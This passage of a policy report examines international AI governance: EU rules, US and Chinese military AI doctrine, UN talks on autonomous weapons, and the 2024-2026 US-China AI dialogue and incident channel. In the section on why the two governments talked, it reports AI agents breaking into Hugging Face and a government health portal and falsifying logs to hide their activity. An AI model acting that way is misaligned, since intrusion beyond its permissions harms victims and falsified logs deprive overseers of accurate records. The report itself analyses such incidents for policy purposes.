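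Copying European rules may not always be desirable either. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who warn that the rules may not suit poorer countries with different social norms and less capacity to enforce them.

Evidence from companies is mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers around the world still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral mentioned the AI Act, and did so in a supplementary document. Privacy policies are weak evidence of the Act's effects because most of its duties concern other matters.

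The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is a better test. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Soares reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Several signatories already had safety plans, so their signatures do not show how much the code changed their behaviour.

In August 2025, OpenAI suggested that California treat developers that had signed the European code as meeting the state's requirements. This resembles the third step in Smuha's argument, except that OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of rules rather than impose costs on its domestic competitors. SB 53, which California adopted the next month, requires safety plans and incident reports, as the European code does. California had its own reasons for both requirements, but the overlap makes it cheaper for a company to follow one standard in both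 places.

Even a strong Brussels effect could not restrain every kind of AI race. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security, and a company can avoid most of its rules by keeping a model out of the European market. The EU would need an agreement with other governments to limit a secret American or Chinese project. After Trump's party lost the November 2026 midterm elections, European leaders renewed their push for a global AI pact, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with the new Congress, but warned that it would take time.

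## Autonomous weapons: national rules and treaty talks

The EU's AI Act leaves out military systems, so limits on AI weapons have to come from armed forces' own rules and from arms control talks. AI weapons are the area where officials have most openly expressed the belief that a rival will ignore ethical limits. Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, warned that the United States might face a competitor more willing to let machines decide whom to kill. He asked how the country should respond if those machines made faster decisions, even bad ones.

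Work's question depends on beliefs about both the technology and the rival. An army whose weapons often choose the wrong targets wastes ammunition and may kill its own troops, so a rival's lack of scruples alone is not a reason to copy the rival. Copying makes sense only if an army that acts faster can win battles it would lose by taking the time to choose targets well.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot decides when it fires. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

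### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets several conditions:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions and reduce the chance that it attacks something its operators did not intend.
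- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander had in mind. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

The directive neither forbids autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. It leaves "appropriate" undefined, so the amount of human judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need.

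Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, which might arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. This exemption partly answers Work's question because it already lets American forces respond at machine speed where speed matters most. A weapon that searches a wide area for people or vehicles to attack is a harder case.

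The United States adopted the directive without waiting for China or Russia to do the same. It had enough reason to act alone, since a weapon that behaves unpredictably endangers the force using it. The 2023 revision kept the main requirements and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews.

Fear of China had more influence on what the Pentagon bought. In August 2023 Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said they would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Her argument was about Chinese capability and did not depend on whether China would respect ethical limits.

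In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a military AI strategy. In it, he told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He also told officials to include terms allowing "any lawful use" in AI contracts. The strategy did not amend Directive 3000.09, but it could change how officials apply the directive, because a reviewer who fears delay may find a lower level of human judgment "appropriate". The strategy's reasoning is close to the belief Abiri calls "Regulation Sacrifice".

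### How Chinese military writers saw the United States

Chinese specialists were meanwhile studying American plans and worrying about their own country's position. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examined all 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in China's largest academic database that had both "intelligent" and "military" in their Chinese titles. The researchers reviewed the articles, which total more than 800,000 characters, and used software to count words and see which ones appeared together. Most of the articles' writers worked at Chinese military institutes, universities and companies.

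Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The writers treated it both as a rival and as a model. Few articles appeared before 2015, when interest grew in response to the "Third Offset", an American strategy for using AI and other new technology to keep a military advantage. Many Chinese strategists believed it was meant to widen the gap with China and Russia. Robert Work, who worried about less scrupulous rivals, had been the strategy's leading advocate in the Pentagon, and the strategy was giving Chinese writers a reason to speed up.

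In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The most cited article in the collection analysed AlphaGo's military potential. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, argued elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so during a war. American advocates of racing make much the same argument about superintelligence.

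The articles overwhelmingly recommended urgent action. They argued that China should follow foreign militaries closely, learn from their successes and mistakes, and put more state support into military AI. Most called for catching up with the United States, not overtaking it, and some described China as also behind Israel and Russia in practical uses. A few urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military.

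This is useful evidence of anxiety in both countries about the other's progress. It is weaker evidence about government policy, since secret documents were unavailable and the articles do not represent the military's official position. The search also probably favoured enthusiasts, because people who write about intelligent military technology tend to believe in it. The collection stops in 2022, before the large increase in military drone use in Ukraine and the latest AI models.

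The study does not show that China would ignore ethical limits. The Chinese writers wanted better military AI, as American planners did, and a country can want that while keeping people in charge of attacks. The researchers advise both countries to give up zero-sum thinking, and the United States to be more confident of its lead. They think careful American practices might spread to China, since Chinese strategists copy American ideas and policies as well as technology. If the researchers are right, Directive 3000.09 may have some influence abroad without a treaty, but Hegseth's preference for speed could spread in the same way.

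### American, Chinese and Russian positions in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty.

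The United States has generally argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that states should work out how to apply it. That law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American delegate asked for several more years of detailed legal and technical work. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. The statement did not mention the conduct of China or Russia.

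Russia has opposed new rules more openly. Its delegate told the same meeting that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how, which would let a state call almost any arrangement "human control".

China's position looks more favourable to a treaty. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A Chinese working paper in 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds. An unacceptable weapon would:

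- carry enough force to kill;
- have no human control at any point in its task;
- be impossible to stop once it had started;
- kill indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances;
- learn by itself and extend its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, as the paper seems to mean, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. An off switch could probably exempt a drone that hunts people by itself. China could support such a ban without giving up any weapon it was likely to build, so its support is little evidence of whether it would accept limits that would constrain it.

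On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text describes what makes a weapon autonomous, confirms that the laws of war apply, and calls for human judgment and control. It also covers measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The United States, Russia and China welcomed the report.

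The agreement required concessions. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had insisted on major changes at the last minute. Brazil said that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, the last of which would help investigators find out who was responsible for an attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites an earlier RBC-Ukraine report that American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The two rivals could therefore agree on keeping their own freedom of action.

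### Voluntary rules and General Assembly votes

Governments have also tried non-binding agreements. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls on states to carry out legal reviews, test systems thoroughly, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

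The first version of the declaration, in February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version that November left this out. A series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has run alongside the declaration.

| Date | Agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
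| November 2023 | Final text of the Political Declaration | Led | Did not endorse |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul summit | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | Declaration, A Coruña summit in Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit endorsed its declaration. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to accept tighter limits than their adversaries. A non-binding declaration should be easiest to accept in that situation, since a state can abandon it if a rival cheats. The United States still refused, which suggests that it objected to more than being bound while others were free. The Trump administration was also hostile to international AI rules in general.

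Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, show much wider support for action. In November 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The full Assembly adopted another resolution on the subject in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)).

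These resolutions do not create binding law, and a state can vote for one while developing the weapons it describes. Still, the votes show a change in American policy. The United States supported the 2023 resolution, but in 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the 2025 resolution mainly arranged more informal discussions in Geneva. Those discussions seem unlikely to have given China a military advantage.

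On the same day, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, although the American and Chinese leaders had agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. States can vote against a resolution while accepting its main principle. This one demanded human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear powers may not want to endorse in this form.

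### The November 2026 conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for such a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states supported a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

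The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument by consensus, which means any party can block it. The instrument might not be legally binding, and the experts may recommend whether it should be. Their previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but they now have to produce the instrument itself.

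Russia seems to have been the main obstacle in the talks. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately delayed them and acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. But the United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States had proposed a five-year process, which Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected because states have negotiated other treaties in 15 months. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed both countries for blocking stronger language.

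Antena 3 lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is striking because it was fighting Russia, which was blocking the rules, and it had more reason than most to fear being the only side that kept them. China risked less, because as long as Russia was certain to object, China could sound cooperative without saying which of its own weapons it would give up.

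It is also unclear how far fear of rivals explains the American position. That fear is a plausible reason to avoid a binding treaty, but the United States would have other reasons even if it trusted China. It has invested heavily in these weapons and expects to be good at building them. If it expects them to help it win, it may not want a ban even if every other state would comply.

### Whether a ban would bind only the scrupulous

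If 120 states banned weapons that attack people without human approval but Russia refused to join, its neighbours would have given up a weapon that Russia could use against them. The countries most likely to honour the ban would also be those whose use of the weapons caused the least concern. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. India, which has two nuclear-armed neighbours, reminded delegates that countries face different security conditions.

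Landmines provide recent evidence for this view. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty had restrained these five democracies for years but not Russia, which had never joined. However, more than 150 other states remained in the treaty, and many of them face no similar threat.

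Rivals have accepted the same ban under the CCW before. In 1995 its members agreed to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them widely. The United States, China and Russia all joined. But blinding lasers offered little that other weapons could not do, so states lost little by giving them up. Autonomous weapons could give armies a larger advantage. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack without its pilot is much harder to stop.

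A treaty could account for the risk of cheating by banning less. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Armies could still use automatic defences against missiles, and perhaps autonomous weapons against tanks or ships. The narrower the ban, the less a state that obeys it loses if its enemy cheats. But a ban as narrow as China's definition would protect hardly anyone.

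Work's argument also needs evidence that rivals are more willing to delegate decisions to machines. An authoritarian government that distrusts its officers might prefer machines, or it might distrust machines too. Russia's resistance to rules shows that it wants freedom to use these weapons, but not that its commanders would let a machine make decisions that American commanders would not, especially since American policy also allows autonomous attacks.

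### Accidents and escalation between enemies

Two enemies can both want to avoid an accidental war. If their autonomous weapons patrol the same sea or border, a mistake by one side's weapons could provoke a response from the other's before any person understands what has happened. Rules that prevent this are useful even if the two governments distrust each other completely.

The benefit depends on who follows the rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two sides' weapons meet 1,000 times a day, and each side's software mistakes a harmless movement for an attack once in two million encounters. Suppose also that a human check before firing would catch nine in ten of these mistakes.

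| Who adds a human check | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 31% |
| One side | 18% |
| Both sides | 4% |

Here a careful state makes itself safer even if its rival does nothing, but both are much safer if the rival is careful too. The calculation treats each mistake as independent, but many weapons may run the same software, so one unusual situation could cause them all to fail together. It also leaves out the delay that checking causes during a real attack. If that delay were likely to lose a battle, a state might accept the greater risk of an accident.

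Human checks do not always work either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries operated largely automatically, and their crews had very little time to question the software's output. A rule that only requires a person to press a button would not have been enough, because people also need time and information to judge whether the software is wrong.

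The best precedent for cooperation between enemies is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions when close together, and to meet every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit either navy's weapons. Dangerous encounters became rarer afterwards, though relations between the two countries were also improving.

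A similar agreement for autonomous weapons could keep them a certain distance from the other side's crewed ships and aircraft, forbid them to fire first in peacetime, and set up a way to report malfunctions. The other side would often be able to see violations. Each government would also have a reason to comply, because it would not want its own weapons to start a war by accident. These rules would do much less for civilians once a war had begun, and protecting civilians is the main reason the Red Cross and most campaigners want a treaty.

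### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Two drones can have the same hardware, but one sends a picture to an operator and waits for permission to attack, while the other attacks as soon as its software recognises a target. The difference may be a single setting. Analysts could count Soviet missile launchers in satellite photographs in 1961, but they could not tell these drones apart in a photograph. An inspector could read the software to confirm how a drone worked that day, but its owner could install a different version the next morning. Few armies would let an enemy read the code, because it could reveal how to deceive or disable the weapon.

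Watching an attack also doesn't show whether a drone is autonomous. A drone that gives off no radio signal might be autonomous, or a pilot might be steering it through a long fibre-optic cable, as pilots do in Ukraine. If a drone does exchange signals with its base, it might only be reporting a target it has already selected.

Even with full access, governments could still disagree about whether a weapon is under human control, because control is a matter of degree. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each. One government could call that human control, while another could say that the killing is automatic and the officer only signs off on it.

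Secure records might help investigators examine a suspicious strike. A weapon could store what its sensors detected, what the software recommended and who approved the attack, in a form that nobody could change without leaving a trace. But a state would have to hand over records of its own possible crimes, along with details of its tactics, and it could claim that the weapon had been destroyed. The experts' text no longer includes traceability, which makes even this limited checking less likely.

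Negotiators could instead limit things that outsiders can see, such as where armed drones operate, how long they stay in the air or how much explosive they carry. These limits would be easier to check, but they would also restrict weapons that people control directly, which many armies now depend on.

The problem affects the United States as much as its rivals. American commanders may follow Directive 3000.09 carefully, but they have no easy way to prove it to China, so a Chinese planner who asked Work's question about the United States would have little evidence for an answer.

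## The United States–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Talks let Chinese planners ask American officials how they mean to use weapons that the planners can't inspect. The two governments held one official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) pointed out in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. They agreed to start a new dialogue and to set up a direct channel for warnings about AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary says they also agreed on a principle for military AI.

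### Geneva and Lima

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to begin government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their industry. Both sides called the talks "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, finds no major agreement in the public accounts and likens the meeting to "setting up the table".

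Biden and Xi reached a clearer result in November 2024, when they met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise covered only the final decision, so either side could still use AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, although a false alarm from such a system could lead a leader to make a terrible mistake. The promise also included no way to check compliance. Neither government had shown any sign of wanting a machine to launch its missiles, so the promise required little of them and revealed little about their intentions. Still, each had publicly accepted a rule that the other could cite if it appeared to break it.

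### The Beijing summit

According to Fudan University, The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May 2026 that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump arrived in Beijing a week later. The Wire China cites officially unconfirmed American press reports that the leaders planned to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source AI tools by non-state groups.

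Bessent was the first to say that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, four days after the visit ended (Malay Mail, 2026). The Chinese government also posted Xinhua's report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), on its website.

Growing trust cannot explain this agreement. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports several signs of tension around the visit. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese companies for providing satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China.

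### What the two governments published in September

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials met in New York beforehand and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

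After the summit, each government published its own text. The table compares the two texts as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
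| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The commitments are almost identical. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, so they probably counted the New York talks as the first one.

The two governments differed over what to call the technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American choice. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* adds that Beijing has not explicitly confirmed Trump's account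 of Xi's reaction. The Chinese government kept using "AI" in its own text, so the White House seems to have presented Chinese politeness as agreement.

If American officials call every chatbot "super intelligence", negotiators who later want to limit AI that far exceeds human ability will need another word for it.

The two sides also described the purpose of the talks differently. According to the Chinese account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". These positions are compatible as long as the talks are limited to exchanging information, but they would conflict if China proposed common rules.

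### Why they talked without trusting each other

In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue two months before the Hugging Face attack, so these incidents can't have prompted the talks, but they help explain why the September agreement included a channel for incidents. At Hugging Face, one American company's agents attacked another American company, and the Australian case involved a friendly foreign government. If an American company's AI agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the United States was attacking them.

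Chinese specialists at Tsinghua CISS, the research centre where Xiao works, have warned about this kind of confusion. Xiao argues that speed makes the problem worse, because investigators often need time to work out who is behind an attack, and AI systems may leave governments less time to judge and respond.

An incident channel requires much less trust than a limit on AI development. Reporting an accident gives away some information, but a country has a strong reason to do it, because its rival might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

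The rival still has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose a cyberattack from American servers shuts down a group of Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that it was an accident, and the United States would report 90 per cent of real accidents. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the officials should change their estimate, depending on how often they think the United States would claim an accident to hide a deliberate attack.

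| Chance that the US would falsely claim an accident | Estimated chance of an accident after a message | Estimated chance of an accident after no message |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 4% |
| 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the message does not change Chinese officials' estimate, because they expect to receive it whether or not it is true. In the middle row, they expect the United States to lie about almost a third of its attacks, but the message still nearly doubles their estimate. A channel can therefore work between governments that distrust each other if each thinks the other is more likely to send a message when it is true than when it is false. Technical evidence that is hard to fake would help further.

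The last column shows that having a channel creates a danger, because silence then makes an attack look more likely. In the first two rows, the estimated chance of an accident falls from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent if no message arrives, even though Washington might be silent only because it doesn't yet know what has happened.

Both leaders probably had reasons for the agreement besides fear of accidents. They wanted to protect their trade truce and needed something to announce after a summit that CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes as "marked more by pomp than substance". A channel was easy to agree on because it did not require either country to slow down its AI companies.

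### How an incident channel would work

A message about an AI accident would have to pass from a company to its government, and then to the other government. Neither government has published a procedure for this, so most of the detail comes from specialists who spoke to VOA. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks each government would first need rules requiring its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot warn a rival about an incident it does not know about.

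The Hugging Face attack shows how difficult this could be. It took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the victim had been Chinese, the US government might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for a week after the attack ended. A reporting law alone would not have solved this, because OpenAI could not have reported its agents' role before noticing it. OpenAI would also have needed to monitor its agents better.

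Neither country has a complete system for such reports. Under SB 53, developers report to California, not to the federal government. China exempts models that are not offered to the public, so its government could be unaware of an accident inside a laboratory.

The governments would then need a threshold for telling each other. Specialists and officials have suggested different ones:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
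- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- The American proposal in New York covered incidents that count as threats to national security.

Triolo's threshold would include the Hugging Face attack, while Chan's might not, since nobody reported physical harm and the economic damage may have been small. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but officials might receive so many minor reports that they overlook a serious one. It would also require companies and governments to admit more embarrassing failures. With a high threshold, the first message might arrive only after the victim has begun to retaliate.

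Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would have good reason to report an attack by criminals operating from its territory, to show that it was not involved. It would not report its own secret operations, so the channel could not cover every dangerous case.

Someone must also receive the message, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson says a warning about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Technical staff could judge whether the evidence was sound but would have no authority to stop a military response, so a serious warning would probably also have to reach a president, who has that authority but may not understand the evidence.

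Even then, the recipient might not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials may stay silent during a crisis to show displeasure, and an automated incident could spread far in that time.

If the recipient does answer, the next step is to contain the damage. Suppose an American company loses control of an agent that has entered a Chinese power company's network. The American side could say when the agent escaped, which servers it was using and how to block it. The Chinese side could confirm what it had seen, cut the agent off and hold off on retaliating while its experts checked the American account. Meanwhile, the American company would try to shut the agent down. But a description of how the agent got in could teach Chinese intelligence a new method of attack,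 and the Chinese reply could reveal weaknesses in the power network. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well both sides protect such information.

The two governments have not publicly defined most of these points. The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. The governments have not said which offices would run the channel, how quickly they would have to reply or whether the sender would have to stop the system that caused the problem. It is also unclear whether the channel has opened.

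Military channels offer a partial model for an AI channel. In September the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2–3 November. Later that month, naval officers meeting in Shanghai reviewed how well the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Similar regular reviews could help an AI channel, because staff who know each other and have practised with minor incidents should handle a serious one better.

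### Shenzhen and Bessent's claim

On 10 November, before the third summit, Bessent said the new dialogue would advance in Shenzhen and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

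Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls again. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that the two sides promised an action plan for a stable relationship and greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when that report appeared. It remains unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as both governments had said it would.

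In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters reported the interview in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's claim. Xi's public remark that AI must stay under human control is consistent with it, but the remark could equally apply to civilian AI, and he had said much the same in September. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

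Bessent may still be right about the military agreement, since he travelled with Trump to the summit and his account of the May agreement proved accurate. But Beijing confirmed the May agreement within days, and by early December there was no sign that it had confirmed this one. The dispute over "super intelligence" also showed that American officials sometimes claim more Chinese agreement than Beijing will acknowledge. Until China confirms the military agreement, it is best treated as an American account of a private conversation.

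Its content is also unclear. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone strike, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. The second is more likely, because the first would conflict with Directive 3000.09, which lets American forces use weapons that choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a plan without understanding it is involved in the decision but may not control it.

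Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that clear limits are necessary because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said China's armed forces have looked to AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Many Chinese military writers had the same worry about the United States, so a vague promise is unlikely to reassure either side.

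### How much the talks have achieved

Those who think the talks are useful expect little from them at first. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". He would like each country to explain how it sees the dangers of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise and the two governments need it most.

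Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder for both. But he accepts that dialogue could help the governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

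The evidence since September mostly supports McGuire. Trump and Xi both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Bessent insisted that the military agreement would not affect competition, and called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

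Even a perfect channel would not make accidents less likely. It could stop a rogue agent from starting a conflict between the two countries, but not from damaging a hospital. Leaders might also present the channel as proof that they have dealt with the risk and feel less pressure to regulate.

It could have the opposite effect if the governments take it seriously. A promise to warn China about accidents would give American officials a reason to require incident reports from AI companies and to make sure developers can tell what their agents are doing. Fear of how a rival might react would then support stricter rules at home. Neither government has yet shown any sign of drawing this conclusion.

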